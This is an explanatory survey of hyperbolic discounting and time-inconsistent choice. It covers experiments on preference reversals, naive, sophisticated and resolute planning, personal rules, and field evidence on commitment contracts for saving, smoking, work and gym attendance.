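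Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who sees a pothole from too far away to judge its size well. Swerving would lower the driver's utility by 2, and hitting this hole would lower it by 4. Most potholes are minor and lower it by 1 on average, so the driver might estimate 1.3, go straight and hit the hole. The mistake comes from a poor estimate, not from caring less about damage that is a few seconds away.

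Unlike ordinary discounting, the model also predicts that moving a pleasant event further away should make it look better if it is less pleasant than others of its kind, because the agent's estimate drifts up towards the average. Gabaix and Laibson support their account mainly with evidence that patience depends on how well a person or animal understands the choice. Monkeys choosing between abstract rewards on a screen behaved as if they discounted at 10 percent a second, but they hardly discounted at all in a foraging task with the same timing. People who had an hour to think before dividing up a piece of work chose more patiently. These findings fit the model, though time to think could also help people resist a temptation they already understand. Gabaix and Laibson expect noise to operate alongside present bias, the extra pull of whatever is immediate (a β below 1 in the quasi-hyperbolic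 form).

The table compares the four kinds of agent.

| Source of the hyperbolic-looking choices | Does the agent reverse its preference as the date nears? | Would it want to bind itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding hyperbolic preferences | Yes | Yes, if it foresees the reversal |
| Unknown constant risk of loss | No | No |
| Reward that may come early | Yes, if it has not come | No |
| Noisy foresight | Yes, on average | No |

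### Asking the same people twice

Since all four agents can look alike on one day, an experiment has to offer the same people the same dated options on two occasions. Even then, a reversal may only mean that someone's circumstances have changed. Random changes should make about as many people more patient as less patient, so a shift mostly in one direction is better evidence of a change in preference. However, noisy foresight can also shift choices in one direction, so the subjects need to know the reward well in advance.

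In a 2015 experiment, Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia the three questions from the previous section. In the first week, students completed lists of choices that showed how much they would need to receive a week later instead of $100 now, and how much they would need in week 5 instead of $100 in week 4. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 now and a larger sum the next week. Other lists used $10. The students met every week for class, so a later payment was no more trouble to collect than an immediate one.

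For each student, a coin toss decided whether the first or the second set of answers about weeks 4 and 5 would count, so a student might have repeated earlier answers just to hedge. Halevy ran a second experiment in which only the later answers counted and the students did not know in advance that they would choose again. He found much the same pattern.

The table shows how many students had each combination of properties in the $100 lists. The numbers in brackets show how many of them became more impatient as the reward got closer, either within the first day's answers or, for those with stationarity only, between the two dates.

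| Properties that held | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 (3) | 6 (5) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (18) | 12 (10) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (8) | 3 (1) |
| None | 24 | 16 |

Only 3 of the 117 students in the first experiment answered as a sliding hyperbolic discounter would (second row, in brackets). The 8 in brackets in the fourth row answered as Sozou's agent would, discounting the first week more steeply and then keeping to the plan. Halevy suggests that such students may not have trusted the experimenter at first. The other 7 in that row were more impatient about the distant week, perhaps because they thought they might miss classes at the end of term.

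In the first experiment, 56 students (48 percent) were time-consistent, or 60 percent if one-dollar differences are ignored. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 37 became more impatient when the date arrived and 24 became less so, a split that chance could easily produce. In the first session, students wanted an average of $103.68 to wait a week in the near term and slightly more, $104.21, to wait a week in the distant future, which is the opposite of present bias. Four weeks later, they wanted $104.92 to wait a week, so they had become less patient in general.

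Many of the reversals may have come from a shortage of cash. In at least one session, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time, even over $110 a week later, and they included 18 of the 37 who had become more impatient. Without these 25, only 19 of the 41 remaining reversals were toward greater impatience. Only 4 of the 25 gave the same answers to the now-or-next-week question on both dates, which looks more like a temporary need for money than a lasting taste for immediate rewards, though leaving them out may also remove the most present-biased people.

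### Money and effort

Halevy's students chose between sums of money. *Working Over Time*, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015), used work instead, because people can save money but not hours of work. The study ran for seven weeks with 102 people in Berkeley. The two jobs were copying out blurred Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

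In week 1, subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five different exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 saved them half a task in week 3, and at another it saved them one and a half. In week 2, on the day the first batch of work was due, they faced the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. One of the decisions, drawn at random, then determined the work they did. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the choices affected their work but not the amount or timing of their pay.

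Subjects assigned about 9 percent more tasks to week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day. When the same subjects divided cash payments between dates, they showed almost no present bias. The shift in tasks is better evidence of a change in preference than Halevy's reversals because it was systematic. It is also hard to attribute to noisy foresight about the work, because subjects had to complete ten tasks of each job before every decision and knew how dull they were. They could still have underestimated how busy they would be that day, but neither noise nor optimism would give them a reason to restrict their later choices. The subjects who showed present bias were the ones who chose to restrict theirs, though only when doing so was free.

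Halevy raises a different objection, that more than the date changed between the subjects' first and later choices. They made the first in a laboratory and the later ones online. The two sets of choices also had different chances of counting, which he argues could by itself make people look inconsistent. In a follow-up that removed the difference in chances, Augenblick and colleagues found a significant gap only at high exchange rates. The finding still holds, but its size is uncertain.

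A 2020 meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer found a similar difference between money and other rewards. It combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. People were present-biased on average, but less so with money. The researchers also found signs that studies showing present bias were more likely to be reported, and the difference shrank when they corrected for this.

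Certainty may matter as much as the type of reward. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger in which people chose between an earlier payment that was certain and a later one with an 80 percent chance of arriving. They preferred the earlier one, but became more patient when the chances were 50 and 40 percent. The later payment was four-fifths as likely as the earlier one in both cases, so someone who multiplied each payment by its probability would treat them alike.

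Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the last-minute choice was certain to take effect. Studies that carry out one randomly chosen decision, such as that of Augenblick and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how far people depart from their plans. Such departures would still be changes of preference, but caused partly by people's attitude to risk.

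## What an agent does when it cannot bind its future selves

An agent whose preferences really change as a reward comes near can sometimes bind itself in advance, for instance with a contract that carries a penalty. Often it can't, and then it needs another way to act. A naive agent follows the plan that looks best now and wrongly expects its later selves (itself at later times) to do the same. A sophisticated agent correctly foresees what those selves will prefer and plans around them. A resolute agent adopts the plan it likes best at the start and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else.

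### Putting things off for ever

The agent that looked only two steps ahead, and so never took the reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or any later one, is naive. It wrongly assumed that its next self would carry out its current plan, no matter how many earlier selves had failed to do so.

A hyperbolic discounter can fall into the same trap. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker with the discount function 1/(1 + t) who can quit at any time before a fixed date of death. The cost of quitting grows by a factor of e^(t/2) over a delay t. If he never quits, he bears no cost until his painful death, whose cost has grown at the same rate. If quitting now costs 1, quitting after a delay t has a discounted cost of e^(t/2)/(1 + t), which is lowest at t = 1, where it is 0.82. He therefore plans to quit one time unit from now, and since the same calculation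 applies at every later moment, he never does. If he starts with ten units left to live, he ends up bearing 148 times the cost of quitting immediately.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports this behaviour in a working program. At each step the program could take a reward of 4 or work on a task that gave a reward of 1,000 after six steps in a row. It knew exactly how its environment worked and planned up to ten steps ahead by sampling possible futures. Over 200 steps, always working on the task earned 33,000 and always taking the small reward earned 792. The researchers gave the program a hyperbolic discount function and tried eleven values of k between 1 and 3. At k = 1.8 it planned, at every step, to take one more small reward and then start the task, so it never started the task and earned 792.

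At the other ten values the program's actions always matched its plans, so an agent can have inconsistent preferences that seldom affect what it does. The value 1.8 deserves little weight. Under the paper's formula, an agent with k = 1.8 values the 1,000 at 100 if it starts at once and at about 85 if it starts a step later, so it should not delay to gain 4. A higher k should also make an agent less patient, but the reported agents became more patient. The simulation shows that a planning program can procrastinate, but it does not reliably show when one will.

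### Planning around later selves

Strotz called the sophisticated agent's method consistent planning. A person who knows he will abandon his favourite plan should, he reasoned, rule it out and choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Later writers turned this into a game in which each step has its own player, who controls only the action at that step and judges the outcome by the weights the agent has at that step. If the game has a last step, the agent can solve it backwards, first working out what the last self will do, then what the self before it will do given that, and so on back to the present.

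Lattimore and Hutter give a small example. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, then at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and go on to step 3, where it gets 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

| What the agent does | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
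|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Goes on, then finishes at step 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Goes on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self most prefers to go on twice, which it values at 9. A naive agent plans to do this, but at step 2 it values finishing at 9 and going on at 6, so it finishes there, which is worth only 5 by its original weights. A sophisticated agent predicts that going on would bring only 5, so it takes the 8.

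If the tempting reward at step 2 is reduced from 3 to 1, the second self values finishing at 3 and going on at 6, so it will go on. A sophisticated first self can then safely pass up the 8 for the 9. Reducing a reward after step 1 has therefore led the agent to go on instead of finishing. An agent that maximised a single discounted sum would never switch in this direction, because a smaller later reward can only lower the value of going on. Lattimore and Hutter use this case to prove that no single list of weights can reproduce everything a sophisticated agent does. The case also explains why such an agent may want to remove options.

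Foresight also leads the smoker to quit. He realises that if he doesn't quit now, his later selves will keep postponing until he dies. He therefore compares a disutility of 1 now with the discounted disutility of a painful death. With ten units of time left to live, the discounted disutility is 148/11, or about 13.5, so he quits at once. He prefers to keep smoking only when he has less than about 2.5 units left.

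Huang and Nguyen-Huu treat this as one round of reasoning, in which the agent asks what is best now if all later selves follow a given policy. The answer becomes the new policy for the next round. They prove that, for discount functions whose rate falls with delay, repeating this from the naive policy always leads to a policy that no self wants to change. The smoker reaches such a policy after one round.

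### When the game has several solutions

A policy is an equilibrium if, at every point the agent might reach, the self at that point does best by following it, assuming all later selves follow it too. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium exists even if the game never ends, as long as the value of the far future shrinks to zero. They cut the game off at later and later steps, solve each shortened game backwards, and show that the solutions lead to an equilibrium of the endless game. There may be several equilibria, and the selves may disagree about which is best.

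The two-step agent's game has exactly two equilibria. If the next self will cash in, the present self prefers to wait for the larger reward. If the next self will carry on, the present self cashes in, because it cares about nothing beyond the next step. The selves therefore alternate. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps cash in, and the agent collects 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the selves at even steps cash in, and it collects 2/3 at step 2.

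Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, because it moves first, should carry on to bring about the second equilibrium. But the second self can make the same argument for the first equilibrium, in which it carries on and the third self collects 3/4. If every self picks the equilibrium it prefers, the agent again postpones forever. Lattimore and Hutter remark that there is surprisingly little research on how the players might settle on one equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to prefer time-consistent weights.

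There can also be infinitely many equilibria. Huang and Nguyen-Huu consider managers who want to sell a company whose value moves at random and who discount the sale price by 1/(1 + t). At the start, their best plan is to sell when the value reaches √(1 + t), a target that rises as they wait. Naive managers remake this plan at every moment with t reset to 0, so they sell as soon as the value reaches 1. For sophisticated managers, any fixed target between 0 and about 0.95 is an equilibrium. They sell earlier than naive managers because they know their later selves will settle for a low price, which makes waiting less attractive. A target of 0 means selling at once at any price, and it is an equilibrium because a self that waits only delays the sale by a moment.

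Continuous time also raises a problem of definition. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of this work, explains that changing an action at a single instant usually has no effect on the outcome, so a self cannot judge the change by comparing the results before and after it. Theorists have therefore let each self control a short interval and asked whether it could gain from a different action as the interval shrinks to zero.

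### Whether foresight helps

A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, as He and Zhou point out, citing a 1999 paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin. In one of that paper's examples, a person has a coupon for one film in the next four weeks, and the films showing in successive weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person gives full weight to the present week and half weight to any later one. A naive person waits in the first two weeks, expecting to see the last film (13 × 1/2 = 6.5), but gives in during the third week and sees the film worth 8. A sophisticated person knows that the third self will give in. Waiting is therefore worth only 4 to the second self, who would take the film worth 5. That makes waiting worth only 2.5 to the first self, who takes the film worth 3.

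Foresight prevents procrastination when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later, as with quitting smoking, but it can make an agent take an immediate reward too early. He and Zhou doubt that agents with foresight or agents without it are better in general, because no agreed standard exists for comparing them. Each self has its own weights, so an outcome that suits one may not suit another.

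Naive and sophisticated agents may save identically. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that if utility is the logarithm of consumption, a sophisticated agent spends the same fraction of its wealth in each period as a naive one, whatever their discount weights. The agent with 66 units to consume over three days consumes 36, 20 and 10 if it is naive. If it is sophisticated, it foresees on Monday that Tuesday's self will take two-thirds of what is left, more than Monday's self would like. With logarithmic utility, Tuesday's overspending lowers the value of the remaining stock by the same amount however large the stock is, so Monday's self has no reason to leave more or less and still consumes 36.

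Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extended the result to utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. If θ is above 1, the sophisticated person saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as the naive one at every age, and if θ is below 1, at most as large. The direction doesn't depend on the discount weights, so it is the same for people who favour the present and people who favour the future.

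If you know your later self will divide your savings in a way you now dislike, each unit you save does you less good, much as if the interest rate had fallen. If you strongly dislike uneven consumption, you save more to make up for the loss. Otherwise you spend more now. In the three-day example, the effect is less than half a percent of Monday's consumption for both θ = 2 and θ = 0.5. Groneck and colleagues simulated a whole life and found differences in consumption of about 1 percent with θ = 2 and much larger ones with θ = 0.5.

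Published estimates of θ fall on both sides of 1, so a government can't assume that people will save more once they understand their own inconsistency. The result also fails when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. The fraction people spend then depends on how much they have, and a sophisticated person can influence the next self's choices by leaving it more or less money.

### Keeping to a plan

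The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can be resolute, which means settling on a plan and then carrying it out because it is the plan. Such an agent need not choose between fooling itself and giving way to its later selves.

McClennen's argument is practical, and the table above illustrates it. A resolute agent goes on twice, which is worth 9 to the first self and 6 to the second. A sophisticated agent finishes at step 1, which is worth 8 to the first self and nothing to the second. Each self, by its own weights, therefore does better if the agent is resolute. McClennen likened this to cooperation between people. The first self gives up a safe reward, the second gives up a temptation, and each is better off than if neither trusted the other.

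Resolution doesn't always benefit both selves. The agent that plans on Monday to turn down 16 on Tuesday for 30 on Wednesday will wait if it is resolute. Monday's self gets what it wanted, but Tuesday's self gives up 16 for something it values at 15 and receives nothing else in exchange, so the argument from cooperation gives it no reason to comply.

Critics object that a resolute agent acts against its present preference even when cooperation pays. At step 2 the agent can choose between outcomes worth 9 and 6 by its current weights. The first self has already passed up the 4, and the agent can't change that now. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an agent has to choose among the options it has when it acts, and that the benefits of having planned earlier are no longer among them. The objection can also be stated as a dilemma. Either the resolution has changed what the agent prefers,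 so there is no temptation left to resist, or it hasn't, and the agent is knowingly choosing what it likes less.

McClennen rejected the principle behind the objection, that an agent should judge its remaining options as if it faced them with no history. He thought that having a plan could rationally affect what an agent prefers, and that agents who choose afresh at every step do worse as a result. David Gauthier proposed a different test. An agent should carry out a plan if it will do better than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. At step 2 the agent compares 6 with 0, so it should go on. The critics answer that the 0 is no longer available either. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to separate acts or to whole plans. The fact that resolute agents end up with more does not settle this, because the critics accept that an agent can benefit from being disposed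 to do something irrational.

Other philosophers defend resolution without asking the agent to choose what it likes less. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), argues that a person can rationally refuse to reopen a settled question, especially when temptation is likely to distort the answer. A person who does this never compares 9 with 6. The argument fits human temptation better than it fits the agents in these models, who recalculate the value of their options at every step and whose later weights are not distorted judgements. Bratman suggested that an agent has reason to keep to a plan if it would later be glad to have done so and would regret giving in. That also seems right for the smoker, but a discount function doesn't specify how an agent will feel about the past, so we can't use it to decide which self's regret should count.

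### Personal rules

George Ainslie, the psychiatrist who proposed the early 1/t formula, described a kind of willpower that doesn't require acting against a present preference. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) and earlier work, he argued that people make personal rules, such as never drinking alone, and treat each choice as a precedent for all similar future choices. Such a person is choosing between two series of rewards, and a hyperbolic discounter may rank the two series differently from a single pair of rewards.

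Suppose the Monday agent, with weights of 1/(1 + t), gets the same offer every week: 16 at once or 30 a day later. Taken alone, today's offer is worth 16 if the agent gives in and 15 if it waits, so it gives in. Valued from today, next week's 16 is seven days away and worth 2, while next week's 30 is eight days away and worth 3.33. If the agent expects to choose next week as it chooses today, giving in both times is worth 18 and waiting both times is worth 18.33, so it waits. With a third week the totals are 19.07 and 20.21. A larger immediate reward takes a longer series to outweigh. If it were 18, the agent would have to treat seven weekly choices as linked before waiting came out ahead.

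Bundling works because a hyperbolic discounter already prefers the larger, later reward in the distant pairs, and the combined strength of those preferences can outweigh its preference for the smaller, sooner reward in the near pair. Bundling can't change the choice of an exponential discounter, who ranks every pair in the series the same way.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea with students in 2001, using money and pizza. The students chose the larger, later reward more often when one decision settled a whole series of choices. Suggesting that today's choice might be a sign of later ones had a weaker effect. The suggestion is closer to Ainslie's theory, since in ordinary life today's choice doesn't bind later ones.

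Today's choice can still affect next week's if the agent's selves expect it to. Suppose that each self waits as long as every earlier self has waited, but takes the 16 once any of them has given in. The first self to give in gains 1 today but loses the later 30s. After a lapse, later selves will give in whatever the current self does, so giving in is its best choice. No self that follows the rule acts against its preferences, so the rule is an equilibrium of the same game that the sophisticated agent plays. It is fragile, because giving in every week is also an equilibrium.

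The series must also have no known end. If the agent knows that the tenth offer is the last, the tenth self will take the 16 because it has no later self to influence. The ninth self can't change that, so it takes the 16 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self, back to the first week.

The more future value depends on today's choice, the less firmly the agent must believe in its rule. If today's choice affects only next week's, waiting today loses 1 in discounted value but gains 1.33 if next week's self also waits. The agent should then wait only if it thinks this raises the chance of waiting next week by at least 75 percentage points. If today's choice affects the next two weeks together, about 47 points are enough.

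This dependence on belief explains several features of willpower that Ainslie described. A lapse does more harm than the loss of one reward, because it weakens the agent's confidence in every later choice. People look for exceptions that will not count as precedents, such as a birthday or a holiday. A clear rule like never drinking leaves less room for such exceptions than a vague one like drinking in moderation, so it is easier to keep. People can also follow rules too closely. Someone who fears that any exception will lead them to abandon the rule may refuse a drink or a day off that all of their selves would have been glad for them to have.

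## Precommitment and what it is worth

Unlike a personal rule, which works only while an agent's later selves believe in it, precommitment doesn't need their cooperation, because it changes their options or the consequences of their choices.

The simplest way to precommit is to remove the tempting option. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and a saver can put money into an account that stays closed until December. An agent can also keep the option but attach a penalty to it, like a smoker who hands over a deposit that he forfeits if he smokes. Or it can hand the choice to someone else. Strotz mentioned actors who hire firms to manage their money, and he thought that joining the army was perhaps the supreme device open to most people. The closed account is no help in an emergency, while the smoker can still smoke if he gives up the deposit. A manager can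 judge whether an emergency is real, but the later self may persuade the manager to give in.

### What Monday would pay to bind Tuesday

On Monday, the earlier agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) values 16 on Tuesday at 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 10. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it will take the 16 unless it binds itself to wait. Binding itself raises the value of its future from 8 to 10, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility on Monday to do so. Alternatively, it would give up as much as 4 on Tuesday or 6 on Wednesday, because it gives those days weights of 1/2 and 1/3. In general, the most an agent will give up is the value of its favourite plan minus the value of the plan its later selves will follow, both by its present weights.

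A naive agent would pay nothing for commitment, because it wrongly expects to wait anyway. An exponential agent would also pay nothing, but it would be right, because its later self will follow its preferred plan with or without commitment.

A penalty can work even if it is much smaller than the sum at stake. On Tuesday the hyperbolic agent values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so a penalty slightly above 1 for taking the 16, due that day, is enough to make it wait, and it never pays the penalty. A penalty of half a unit is worse than none, because the agent still takes the 16 and is left with 15.5, which is worth 7.75 on Monday instead of 8.

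The arrangement also has to bind Tuesday's self, who would pay up to 1 to get out of it. If a friend is holding the money and will release it for less, both gain by cancelling the deal. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson raises this problem for contracts that force a person to save. He adds that American courts will generally not enforce a penalty larger than the other party's loss, and a bank loses nothing when a customer fails to save.

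The price of 2 measures what binding is worth to Monday's self. Tuesday's self would rather not be bound, and Strotz's theory gives no reason to side with Monday. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, give the example of a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. Knowing that his preference will change doesn't tell him which to buy. They contrast him with a diner who always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, and who corrects a bias he recognises by phoning in his order at three. Strotz trusted people to decide how much to save starting a couple of years from now, but distrusted decisions that gave them something immediately and left them worse off later. Shefrin and Thaler object that this was his own judgment and did not follow from his model. They replace his series of selves with a "planner", who cares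 about the person's whole life, and a series of "doers", who each care only about the present moment.

### Assets that are slow to sell

An agent can bind itself without signing a contract if it owns something that is hard to turn into cash. The agent with 66 units to consume over three days planned on 36, 18 and 12, but on Tuesday it wanted to change the last two amounts to 20 and 10. If on Monday it puts 12 units into an account that opens on Wednesday, it can spend only 18 on Tuesday and has to follow the plan.

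Laibson modeled an economy in which consumers have quasi-hyperbolic preferences and hold two assets. They can spend the liquid asset at once, but they must order a sale of the illiquid one a period before they receive the money. Each self can therefore limit how much of its savings the next self can reach, but it cannot lock away the next self's wages. Under Laibson's assumptions, each self spends all the cash it can get, including those wages, so spending rises and falls with predictable changes in income even if the consumer is rich. Economists had observed this pattern and found it hard to explain, because wealthy people could easily smooth their spending.

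Laibson counts over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in assets that American households held at the end of 1994 as illiquid, including pensions, houses, land and private businesses. This is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because people buy houses to live in and pensions come with tax advantages.

The model also implies that easier credit can do harm, because the illiquid asset no longer restrains consumers who can borrow against it immediately. The share of American families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 percent in 1970 to 54 percent in 1989, and the average personal saving rate fell from 7.3 percent in 1946–1984 to 5.3 percent in 1985–1994. Laibson suggests that the spread of credit cards helped to lower the saving rate, though much else changed in those years. He also calculates that, to accept the switch to instant credit, a consumer would need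 a single payment of 1.6 percent of output if β is 0.8, 9 percent if β is 0.6, and 29.5 percent if β is 0.4. A consumer with a β very close to zero would welcome instant credit, because the chance to spend more now would outweigh everything else.

Laibson acknowledges that these figures leave out emergencies, when quick access to money is valuable. The gain can also be tiny. By Monday's weights, locking up the 12 units is worth only about 0.3 units out of the agent's 66, because Tuesday's self would have departed from the plan by 2 units.

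### Temptation without a change of mind

People may also restrict their choices even if their preferences never change. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows she will crave the hamburger at noon. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the craving. If both dishes are on the menu, she may resist the hamburger, but resisting takes effort.

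Their theory gives each option two values. The commitment utility, u, is how good the option is if nothing else is available, and the temptation value, v, is how strongly it attracts her. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. She chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the temptation value of the most tempting option and that of the one she chooses.

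Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 6. With both on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian dish, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 9, but the temptation of the hamburger reduces the menu's value to 10 − 3 = 7. Removing a hamburger that she isn't going to eat is therefore worth 3 to her. A sophisticated agent of Strotz's kind would gain nothing by removing it, because no later self would choose it. If the hamburger's temptation value were 5, she would choose it, and the menu would be worth 6.

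Séverine Toussaert tested this difference in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. Her subjects worked on a dull task and could be offered a tempting story to read. A quarter to a third of them wanted the story to be unavailable even though they expected to resist it. When a random draw gave them access anyway, nearly all of them resisted. Discounting alone does not explain why they wanted to avoid the offer.

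In other cases the two theories predict the same behaviour but disagree about whether it is good for the person. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer consider a consumer who buys an illiquid asset because she would spend a liquid one too early. On Strotz's reading, the purchase helps her present self and hurts the later self who wanted to spend. On Gul and Pesendorfer's, high spending is a temptation that she would find too hard to resist, so she is better off in every period without that option. Her choices alone cannot show which reading is right. Gul and Pesendorfer's gives a clearer verdict because it assumes that her preferences stay the same, which her choices do not establish.

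The theory depends on an axiom called set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu must be no better than A and no worse than B. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. A dieter who doesn't know whether she will crave chocolate or crisps could reasonably rank a menu with both below a menu with either one alone, since the menu with both is more likely to tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that random temptations could violate the axiom, and excluded them to keep the theory close to the standard one.

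### The cost of lost flexibility

So far Monday's self has known what Tuesday will be like. Suppose instead that Tuesday may bring an emergency in which the immediate reward is worth 40 rather than 16, while Wednesday's reward is still worth 30. Monday's self agrees that Tuesday's self should take the immediate reward in an emergency, because it values the 40 at 20 and the 30 at 10. The table shows what Monday's self expects from three arrangements.

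| Chance of an emergency | No commitment | Immediate reward removed | Penalty of 2 for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 9.2 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 25 percent | 11 | 10 | 12.25 |

If the chance of an emergency is 10 percent, the agent would give up at most 0.8 to remove the option, down from 2. If the chance is above one in six, it prefers to leave Tuesday's self free to choose. The penalty works better than removing the option because it prevents an ordinary lapse but still allows a justified one. The penalty has to be the right size, since a penalty of 2 would not prevent the lapse if the tempting reward were 18.

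Precommitment can backfire because of small everyday surprises as well as rare emergencies. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) models a person deciding whether to go to the gym when the effort of going varies from day to day. In a simple version, every level of effort between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and she expects her later self to count the future benefits at 80 percent of their value. She will bind herself to go only if the effort would outweigh the full benefits on fewer than one day in six. If such days were more common, she would lose more on them than she would gain on the days she would otherwise have wrongly skipped.

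### Pigeons, savers, smokers and typists

Animals can learn to remove a temptation. In 1972, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The birds took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a wait of T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons chose the key that kept both options and then took the smaller reward. When T was long, they chose the key that led only to the larger one. An animal that valued grain in proportion to its eating time, and weighted a reward t seconds away by 1/(1 + t), would switch when T reached 3.

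Ainslie reported a stricter test in 1974. His ten pigeons could peck a key for a small, immediate reward or hold back and get a larger one later, and most of them pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. He then let them peck a different key earlier in the trial to prevent the first key from appearing. Three of the ten learned to do so consistently, and they stopped pecking the earlier key when it no longer had this effect. The birds had learned over many trials what followed each key, so they could have done this without foreseeing that their preference would change. The results do show that their preference depended on how near the rewards were.

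In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account with restricted withdrawals. Except in an emergency, customers could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28 percent of those who received the offer opened one. After a year, balances had grown by about 80 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. Women whose answers to questions about money showed a falling discount rate were more likely to open an account. That fits the theory, although a locked account can also protect savings from a spouse or relatives.

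Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher contract with Philippine smokers in 2010. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers offered the contract signed up. This group as a whole, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, the contract produced about 27 extra quitters for every 100 signers. Most signers still failed the test and lost their deposits.

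In 2015, Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan reported a year-long experiment with data-entry workers in India. On some days workers could set a target. They earned half the usual rate for each entry if they missed it and only the usual rate if they met it, so the contract could never pay more than the ordinary one. Workers chose a target above zero about a third of the time, and offering the choice raised output by about 2 percent. Workers also typed more as payday approached, as people with present bias would. Those whose output rose most before payday were more likely to set a target and gained more from it, and this link grew stronger with experience. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

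Later trials show that people often choose the wrong terms. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let low-income savers in the Philippines design their own deposit schedule and set their own penalty for missing a deposit. The offer increased average savings considerably, but 55 percent of those who took it up defaulted and lost money. John attributes this to their choosing penalties too small to change their behaviour, as the half-unit penalty was for the hyperbolic agent. People who are only partly aware of their self-control problem are especially likely to do this, since someone unaware of it would not sign and someone fully aware of it would choose a larger penalty.

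Softer commitments may avoid some of these losses. In a 2025 study, Laura Derksen and colleagues compared deposits with ordinary clinic appointments for HIV testing in Malawi. The appointments carried no fine but greatly increased testing, while many people who staked money lost it. In a 2019 study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, Frank Schilbach found strong demand for commitment, with over half willing to give up money to receive payments that depended on their being sober.

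### Choosing commitment by mistake

Researchers have often taken demand for a commitment contract as a sign that people know they are time-inconsistent. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only advantage is the pressure to go. Yet 64 percent chose it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went 3.5 more times on average.

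The researchers also offered $80 on the condition that members went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent chose these contracts, although few people need help staying away from a gym. Carrera and colleagues report in the published version (2021) that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Some may have misjudged the contracts' value, and others may have liked saying yes. Even random errors inflate demand for something that few people want. If 5 percent of people truly want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option one time in ten, 14 percent will choose it.

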